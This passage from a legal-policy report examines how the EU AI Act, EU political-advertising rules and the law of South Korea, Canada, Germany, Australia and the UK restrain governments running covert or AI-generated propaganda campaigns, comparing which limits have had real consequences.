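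If the farmer's posts carried an "AI-generated" label, readers would have no reason to believe his testimony, so the Act could stop this campaign without requiring the ministry to name itself. Under the Commission's interpretation, a realistic AI-made profile photograph would also need a label.

None of these rules would apply if officials invented the farmer and wrote his posts themselves. The Act also would not have covered the SBA's 1986 editorials or Armstrong Williams's commentary. A European government that wants to deceive its citizens can avoid the AI rules by paying people to write, though that costs more and involves more potential witnesses.

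The ministry could also give real supporters a tool that writes posts for them, an AI version of EPA's Thunderclap campaign. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity don't have to label what they publish. The Commission doesn't extend this exemption to people who act on behalf of an organisation or under its authority, but a volunteer who agrees with the ministry and clicks "post" would not clearly be doing either.

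### Police and security services

Article 50 waives the labels where a law authorises the use of AI "to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences". This plainly covers undercover work, but preventing crime can also involve persuading the public. The Commission gives the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. A police force might also want to publish a lifelike video of a fatal drug overdose that never happened. Whether it could leave off the label would depend on how specific the authorising law had to be. GAO read an authorising law narrowly in the case of the American drug-policy office.

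The exclusion for national security is wider. The Act does not apply to AI systems when governments use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body does the work. A security service that used invented citizens to counter Russian propaganda among its own population could argue that the whole operation was exempt, but a press office promoting a power line could not. The AI Act has no equivalent of section 398, which protects Americans from their own military's clandestine campaigns, so any such limit in Europe must come from other law.

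### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI outright, and a label does not make them lawful. Governments and companies both have to obey it. To break its ban on manipulation, a use of AI must meet all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
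- It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the Commission's separate guidelines on Article 5, subliminal techniques include images or sounds too brief or subtle to notice. Governments have little reason to use them, because ordinary arguments work well enough.

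Ordinary political persuasion will rarely break the ban. A signed chatbot that argues for a higher retirement age influences people without impairing their ability to decide. The invented farmer is a closer case, because the ministry deliberately deceives readers about who is speaking and how many people agree. But it is hard to identify the harm to a voter who comes to support a power line, and a judge would be reluctant to rule that people harm themselves or others by holding the wrong political opinion. Deceiving thousands of voters arguably harms a group, or democracy itself, but the Act refers to harm to persons and groups, and harm to democracy is difficult to prove from a few hundred posts.

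The ban is more useful where deception leads to physical or financial harm. A government campaign that used AI personas to persuade people to refuse a safe vaccine, as the American military did with fake accounts in the Philippines, could meet every condition of the ban. So could a benefits agency's chatbot that deliberately misled people about their rights so that they did not claim money they needed. If the chatbot exploited a person's age, disability or poverty, a neighbouring ban would apply, which has the same harm threshold but does not require deception.

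Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, emphasises in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. A year after the AI Act's bans took effect, there was little practice to learn from. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

### Political advertising

The EU also has a law that concerns the source of a message, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It adopted the regulation partly because political advertising can spread disinformation, especially when it does not disclose its political nature (European Union 2024, preamble). The rules have applied since 10 October 2025 and require clear labels and a notice with details such as the sponsor's contact information (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes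 into force*).

Official information is largely exempt from the EU's political advertising rules. EACA's *Political Advertising Regulation* (2025), a guide from the advertising agencies' trade body, lists official sources among the exclusions. Google's policy page, *European Union (EU) political advertising*, describes exceptions for official messages strictly about how to take part in elections and for public communication that "aims to provide official information to the public" on behalf of a public authority. A ministry's advertisement explaining a new tax would fit the second exception, but one urging people to vote for the governing party would not. President Trump's $20 million of television advertisements, broadcast weeks before an election, would have been difficult to defend as official information.

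The remaining cases are advertisements that explain a policy to build support for it. Governments publish many of these and can usually describe them as information. As a result, the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to name themselves, exempt much of what governments publish. The EU's AI rules do apply to governments but mostly don't require them to name themselves.

### What applies in December 2026

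EU lawmakers delayed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They did not delay the duties that matter most to a ministry's press office:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbot disclosure, and labels on deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
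| Machine-readable marks, for systems released on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for most listed high-risk uses of AI | 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 |

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Because of the last delay, governments and campaigns will not face the stricter controls on these systems for another year.

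The Commission also does not require deployers to go back and label deepfakes they made before 2 August 2026, but text from before that date needs a label if they publish it afterwards. A ministry could argue that it can still publish a fake video it made in July without a label.

A code of practice gives deployers practical steps for labelling. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary. The Commission has also proposed standard "AI-generated" icons, which are reproduced in the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026). In its guidelines, the Commission promises that regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while non-signatories should expect to explain their own methods and may get more requests for information. Signing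 does not guarantee that a ministry has complied with the law, and lawmakers described such codes in the Digital Omnibus as having "limited legal effect".

### Who can fine a ministry

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the penalty rules reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each country decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, so a government can limit the fines its own ministries might face. The state also designates the national regulator that would investigate its ministries. Countries had to do this by August 2025, and some were late.

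An outside body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. It can fine them up to €750,000 for breaking Article 50 and up to €1.5 million for breaking Article 5. The fines go into the EU's general budget, so the publicity would probably hurt an institution more than the payment.

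Europeans who object to a government campaign have one advantage over Americans, which is that anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the regulator without showing standing. The machine-readable marks may also help people find cases. A reader could run the farmer's photograph through a detector, which would show that he was artificial but would not connect him to the ministry.

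## How do other democracies restrain covert campaigns?

The EU's AI rules may lead to disclosure that a citizen praising a new power line was generated by AI, but they mostly leave it to national law to deal with the ministry responsible. South Korea has imprisoned officials over a covert online campaign, and Canada's military shut down one of its own. Courts in Germany and Australia have ruled on publicity that governments ran openly. The United Kingdom relies on codes for its officials, including a policy on generative AI.

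### South Korea's spy agency and the 2012 election

In December 2012 the conservative Park Geun-hye won South Korea's presidential election with 51.6% of the vote to Moon Jae-in's 48%. Before the election, agents of the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, had posted 110,000 messages on bulletin boards, Twitter and other platforms, according to Yoo's *Former South Korean Spy Chief Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*. The messages often portrayed Park's opponents as North Korean sympathisers. The agents did not reveal whom they worked for, so readers would have taken them for ordinary users.

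Prosecutors charged Won Sei-hoon, who ran South Korea's spy agency from 2009 to 2013, and courts ruled on his case five times. Snopes' *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts to Sway 2012 Election* (2017) gives the early history. In September 2014 a court convicted him but suspended his two-and-a-half-year sentence, and acquitted him of breaking the law that bars public officials from meddling in elections. In February 2015 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to three years in prison, saying he had neglected "the duty of political neutrality", as DW's *South Korea jails former spy chief* (2015) reported. That July the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because it found no explicit link between Won's instructions and the writings and hundreds of Twitter accounts in the case.

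The High Court sentenced Won to four years in prison at his retrial, according to AFP's *South Korea's former spy chief jailed for election meddling* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in April 2018. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling* reported that 11 of the 13 justices agreed he had broken both the election law and the law governing the agency.

Won's other trial is closer to what GAO calls covert propaganda, because it was not only about an election. The Business Recorder reported that he had hired civilians to write online comments in favour of the government of Lee Myung-bak, Park's predecessor. An appeal court gave him seven years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon Sentenced to 7 Years in Appeal Trial*. A retrial later raised the sentence to nine, according to a news report that Ujasusi Blog reposted as *South Korea*.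 Part of that sentence was for using the agency's money to bribe Lee, but the retrial court described Won's conduct as interference in politics that had no bearing on national security.

The Supreme Court also upheld an 18-month sentence for one of Won's subordinates, who had told staff in the agency's psychological operations unit to post comments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former NIS Comment Chief Yuseongok Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*. The charges against him included causing a loss of state funds. An American agency that runs a covert campaign also misspends public money, but no American prosecutor is known to have charged anyone for doing so.

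Prosecutors brought the first case against Won in 2013, while the president his agents had helped was in office. This suggests that South Korea's courts and prosecutors did not just wait for a change of government. But the wider investigation began only after Moon, the target of the 2012 messages, became president in 2017. If the party behind a covert campaign kept winning elections, the campaign might lead to one conviction instead of several.

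South Korea's law would probably apply unchanged if software had written the comments. Won's offence was ordering his agency to interfere in politics, and a director who told one officer to run a thousand AI personas would be giving the same kind of order. The director's lawyers could point out that the Supreme Court had described civil servants acting collectively, but the officer would still be a civil servant abusing his position.

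Proof would be harder if one officer ran the campaign with a chatbot, because prosecutors would have fewer people to question. Won got a retrial in 2015 because of doubts about the link between his instructions and the accounts, even though his campaign used many agents, each a possible witness. Prosecutors might have better documents, though, if they could get the prompts, since an instruction to write against a named candidate is more explicit than a director's general wishes.

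### The Canadian military's pandemic plan

On 8 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the headquarters that runs Canada's military operations sent its units a plan for information operations, the military's term for activities meant to influence what people think and do. The plan was part of the military's help to civil authorities, and it was aimed at Canadians. *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021* (Boudreau, 2022), a study for the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, quotes the plan's objectives, which included that Canadians be "deterred from participating in Civil Disobedience" and that they comply with health measures.

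Boudreau thought the plan read like a template from the war in Afghanistan. The plan told units to conduct "village assessments", to treat religious leaders as a key audience, and to be ready to use portable radio stations and loudspeakers on vehicles. An army review later found that the military could not lawfully use the radios in Canada because it had no licences for them.

Canada's federal government had not asked for the campaign and cabinet had not authorised it, according to *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques* (Pugliese, 2021). General Jonathan Vance, then head of the armed forces, heard about it from his staff on 19 April and ordered it stopped the next day. Canadians learned of the campaign in July, after soldiers who doubted the legality of their orders contacted Pugliese, a reporter for the Ottawa Citizen.

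How much covert persuasion took place is disputed. Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general who investigated for Vance, found no evidence of unsanctioned activities. But he had three weeks over Christmas to investigate, and according to the headline of a June 2021 CBC report that Boudreau cites, the campaign continued after Vance shut it down. It is clearer that the military watched people. An army team in Toronto collected information from Canadians' social media accounts, and one of its interests was the Black Lives Matter movement.

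The best-documented deception reached the public by accident. In September 2020, army reservists in Nova Scotia who were practising psychological operations wrote a letter that appeared to come from provincial officials and warned that grey wolves newly introduced to the area were on the loose. They also played wolf sounds through loudspeakers. A soldier who found a copy of the letter thought it was real and sent a photograph to his spouse, who shared it, and worried residents began to call local officials. Investigators found that the soldier responsible and more than two-thirds of the unit had no training in psychological operations.

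A few weeks later the Ottawa Citizen reported that the military planned to create an organisation to influence Canadians as well as people abroad. The defence minister's press secretary replied that no such plan had been approved or would be. Three days after the story, on 5 November 2020, Vance ended the whole programme, which had been under development for more than five years.

Gosselin and Boudreau disagree about why it went so far. Gosselin thought the operations headquarters had "loosely interpreted" a 2018 policy and assumed powers it did not have. Boudreau thinks the staff did more or less what the policy told them. The policy called for activities to persuade or even coerce approved targets during "all defence activities and operations", and nobody had excluded operations at home. Stricter discipline would fix the problem if Gosselin is right but not if Boudreau is, which matters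 for any rule that relies on officials' restraint. The quoted wording seems to support Boudreau, and so, in part, does Gosselin's report, which recommended clearer policies and separate instructions for operations inside Canada.

In a June 2021 document, the military's acting head and the defence department's top civilian official admitted "missteps" and wrote that the plan to involve public affairs officers in influence work was incompatible with government policy. They sent it to selected journalists on the day Parliament rose for the summer. They had also ordered new policies and expected them by the end of 2021, but the policies were still unfinished in February 2022.

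The Canadian military reprimanded some of the soldiers who had complained about an order to monitor people's online activity, according to CBC News' *Military reprimanded soldiers who raised concerns about monitoring Canadians online during COVID-19* (2026). The reprimands give soldiers a reason to keep quiet about similar orders in future, although soldiers' complaints exposed this one.

In July 2020 Vance said that the military would not conduct information operations on domestic missions or against domestic audiences, except when authorised to defend Canada against an armed adversary. This rule would apply unchanged to AI, because it depends on who the audience is, not on whether a soldier or a language model writes the message. But Vance gave the rule orally, and a later commander could drop it just as easily. American law is firmer, since Congress wrote the ban on clandestine military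 campaigns aimed at Americans into a statute.

Canada also has an outside body that reviews military intelligence, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, though it has so far examined only the collection of information. Bronskill (2026), in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*, reported in November that the agency found the military could legally collect publicly available information online, but that the military's policy did not adequately address the privacy risks. A military that wanted to tailor AI-written messages to Canadians would probably start by collecting this kind of information.

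### German parties and the duty of neutrality

Political parties in Germany can take the government to the Federal Constitutional Court if ministers use their office against them. The court protects the parties' right to equal opportunities, so ministers must stay neutral between parties when acting officially. These cases concern open statements rather than covert ones.

In 2015 Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research published a press release entitled "Red Card for the AfD" on its website, about the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The party sued and won. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) held that the government may explain its policies and respond objectively to criticism of them, but has no "right to counter-attack" when someone attacks it unfairly.

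The court applied the same duty to Chancellor Angela Merkel four years later. In February 2020 the parliament of the state of Thuringia had elected a premier with the AfD's votes. Merkel criticised the election at a press conference with the South African president, and the government posted her remarks on its websites. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election of the Minister-President* (2022) reports that both the remarks and their publication violated the AfD's rights. According to the headnotes of the court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 15 June 2022* (2022), a chancellor may comment on a wider range of political matters than other ministers but has the same duty of neutrality.

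Three of the eight judges disagreed, and *Das Merkel-Urteil verpasst die Chance, den Willen zur Verfassung zu stärken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argued that the majority had stretched the duty too far. It noted that Merkel could lawfully have said the same thing if she had first made clear that she was speaking as a party politician. A German chancellor who wants to attack a party must therefore tell her audience that she is not speaking for the government. This is almost the reverse of the American rule, which requires an agency to tell its audience that the government is speaking.

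The German duty would still apply if a ministry had AI make the message. If the ministry posted AI-made pictures mocking an opposition politician, as the White House did with Jimmy Gomez, the politician's party could sue, and a statement that "the memes will continue" would sound much like a counter-attack. The duty would also plausibly cover a ministry that used invented citizens to attack the AfD. Its lawyers might argue that anonymous posts do not draw on the authority of the office, but officials would have used public staff and software to make them. Before it could sue, the AfD would have to find out that the ministry was responsible.

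The duty is also no help against covert campaigns that don't involve political parties. Messages from invented pensioners praising a pension reform, for example, would not clearly infringe a party's rights if they mentioned no party.

The penalty is also light. In the AfD cases, the court declared that the government had broken the constitution, and it ruled on Merkel six months after she had left office. But a German party has less to prove at the start than the plaintiffs in the American lawsuits over the 2026 advertisements. The Democrats needed to show an urgent harm to get a longer ban, while the AfD had to show only that the government had infringed its right to equal opportunities.

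### Australia's challenge to advertising for WorkChoices

In May 2005 the Australian prime minister, John Howard, announced changes to employment law known as WorkChoices. The Australian Council of Trade Unions responded with rallies and advertisements, and on 9 July the government began its own campaign in newspapers and on television and radio. Greg Combet, the unions' leader, and Nicola Roxon, the opposition's spokeswoman on legal affairs, sued. They argued that Parliament had never provided money for the campaign, not that the government was hiding its role.

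The High Court ruled against Greg Combet and Nicola Roxon within three months. The High Court of Australia's public summary, *Greg Combet and Nicola Roxon MP v Commonwealth of Australia* (2005), says that the year's main spending act permitted the campaign. Because of that ruling, the judges did not have to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, according to the orders in the High Court of Australia's *Combet v Commonwealth of Australia* (2005).

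The judges disagreed about how to read a spending law. In *Does the Public Purse have Strings Attached?*, Ziegert explains that the majority decided the case by interpreting the act, while the minority insisted that any interpretation had to respect Parliament's constitutional role in overseeing government spending. If an act describes its purposes very broadly, almost any advertisement will serve one of them, and Parliament's control over spending becomes a formality.

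Australia's High Court returned to this problem in a 2017 case about money for a postal survey on same-sex marriage. The constitution requires Parliament to set a purpose for the money it provides. The judges acknowledged that some might doubt whether such broad purposes meet that requirement, but said that Parliament decides how specific to be. AUSPUBLAW's *Wilkie v Commonwealth* (2017) points out that this is the reasoning of the Combet case, which many lawyers regard as disastrous for parliamentary scrutiny.

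The court's answer is reasonable in theory, because a parliament that wants tighter control can write tighter laws. But an Australian government drafts the spending bills and usually controls the lower house that passes them, so it largely chooses its own limits. A Senate committee reached a similar view in the Parliament of Australia's *Appropriations process and the WorkChoices campaign*, which describes an "overall weakness in the accountability framework for government advertising" and gives WorkChoices as the clearest recent example.

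No one stopped the advertisements or paid a penalty. The Australian ruling would also make it hard to challenge a covert campaign under spending law. If a broad purpose covers open advertisements for an employment law, it would probably also cover invented workers who praise that law online, and spending on an AI campaign could go unnoticed among a department's ordinary running costs. The American rider avoids this problem by prohibiting a particular kind of spending, however broadly Congress has described what agencies may buy. The Trump advertisements of 2026 also ran into trouble because their funds were approved for a much narrower purpose than the funds in the Australian case.

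### British rules for government communicators

The United Kingdom has the most detailed AI rules for government communicators of these five countries. Government Communications, the body for communicators across the British government, last updated its generative AI policy on 1 August 2025. The policy is a code for officials and contractors and has no penalties.

The policy encourages communicators to use AI widely. They may use it to draft text, summarize a policy for different audiences, make pictures for particular regions, and produce local versions of campaign videos. Many already have an in-house tool, live since April 2025, that offers ready-made prompts and writes first drafts, according to OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026).

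Some of the policy's limits are stricter than anything in the American ban. Communicators may not create content that misleads, or alter existing content in a way that removes or replaces its original meaning. An official who added tears to a photograph of an arrested lawyer would clearly break this rule, even if he posted the result under the government's name. The rule would probably also stop a ministry from inventing a baker to praise its loans. The policy's consent rule would not, because it requires written consent only when the government copies a real person's likeness. Those uses of a real person's likeness also go on a public record.

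The policy is weaker on disclosure. The government promises to tell people when they are dealing with an AI service and not a human. It will declare its other uses of AI "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign", so the promise does not cover campaigns where a declaration would be awkward. The AI policy itself does not require a message to name the government as its source. For general standards of conduct, it refers officials to the Civil Service Code and to separate guidance on propriety.

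A campaign that wrote a different message for each reader would face less strict review than a poster would. People must be involved in both producing and reviewing fixed content such as press releases. For chatbots and advertisements generated in real time, human oversight covers design and testing before launch, so officials need not read each message.

The government also lets AI companies' programs read its campaign websites so that chatbots and AI search tools can repeat official information. It reasonably argues that people who ask a chatbot about a public service should get accurate answers. But the policy does not require communicators to write these pages so that the government's name stays with the text when AI tools repeat it. The name could be lost, as it could with the imagined page on crop insurance.

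Enforcement depends on ministers answering to Parliament. In January 2026 a member asked what the Cabinet Office was doing to ensure that AI-driven communications were accurate and authoritative. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the responsible minister, listed the government's guidance, including the AI policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Information Services* (2026). That was a fair answer to a general question, but members can ask about specific campaigns only if they have heard of them. Contractors must also follow the AI policy, although it leaves them responsible for their own use of AI.

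### Which limits have had consequences

Criminal law is by far the strongest restraint. South Korea is the only one of the five countries where officials went to prison, and its courts punished both Won, who gave the orders, and a subordinate. But Won's final sentence for the election messages came more than five years after the vote, and by then Park had already lost the presidency over other allegations.

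The Canadian military's self-restraint ranks second because it ended a covert plan within weeks and an entire programme within months. No court did anything comparable. But the general who stopped the plan acted on his own authority, and those reprimanded included people who had complained.

I would put Germany's constitutional court third.

The court's rulings bind the government, and a party can obtain one without proving that any voter changed his mind. So far they have dealt only with statements that ministers made openly, and the ministers have faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

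The British codes rank fourth. They seem to forbid more kinds of deception than the laws of the other four countries, but no one is known to have faced consequences under the AI policy. Australia's spending law ranks last because opponents of a government campaign relied on it in the country's highest court and lost. Parliament could strengthen the law by adding a clause like the American rider to its yearly spending acts, if the government that drafts them agreed.
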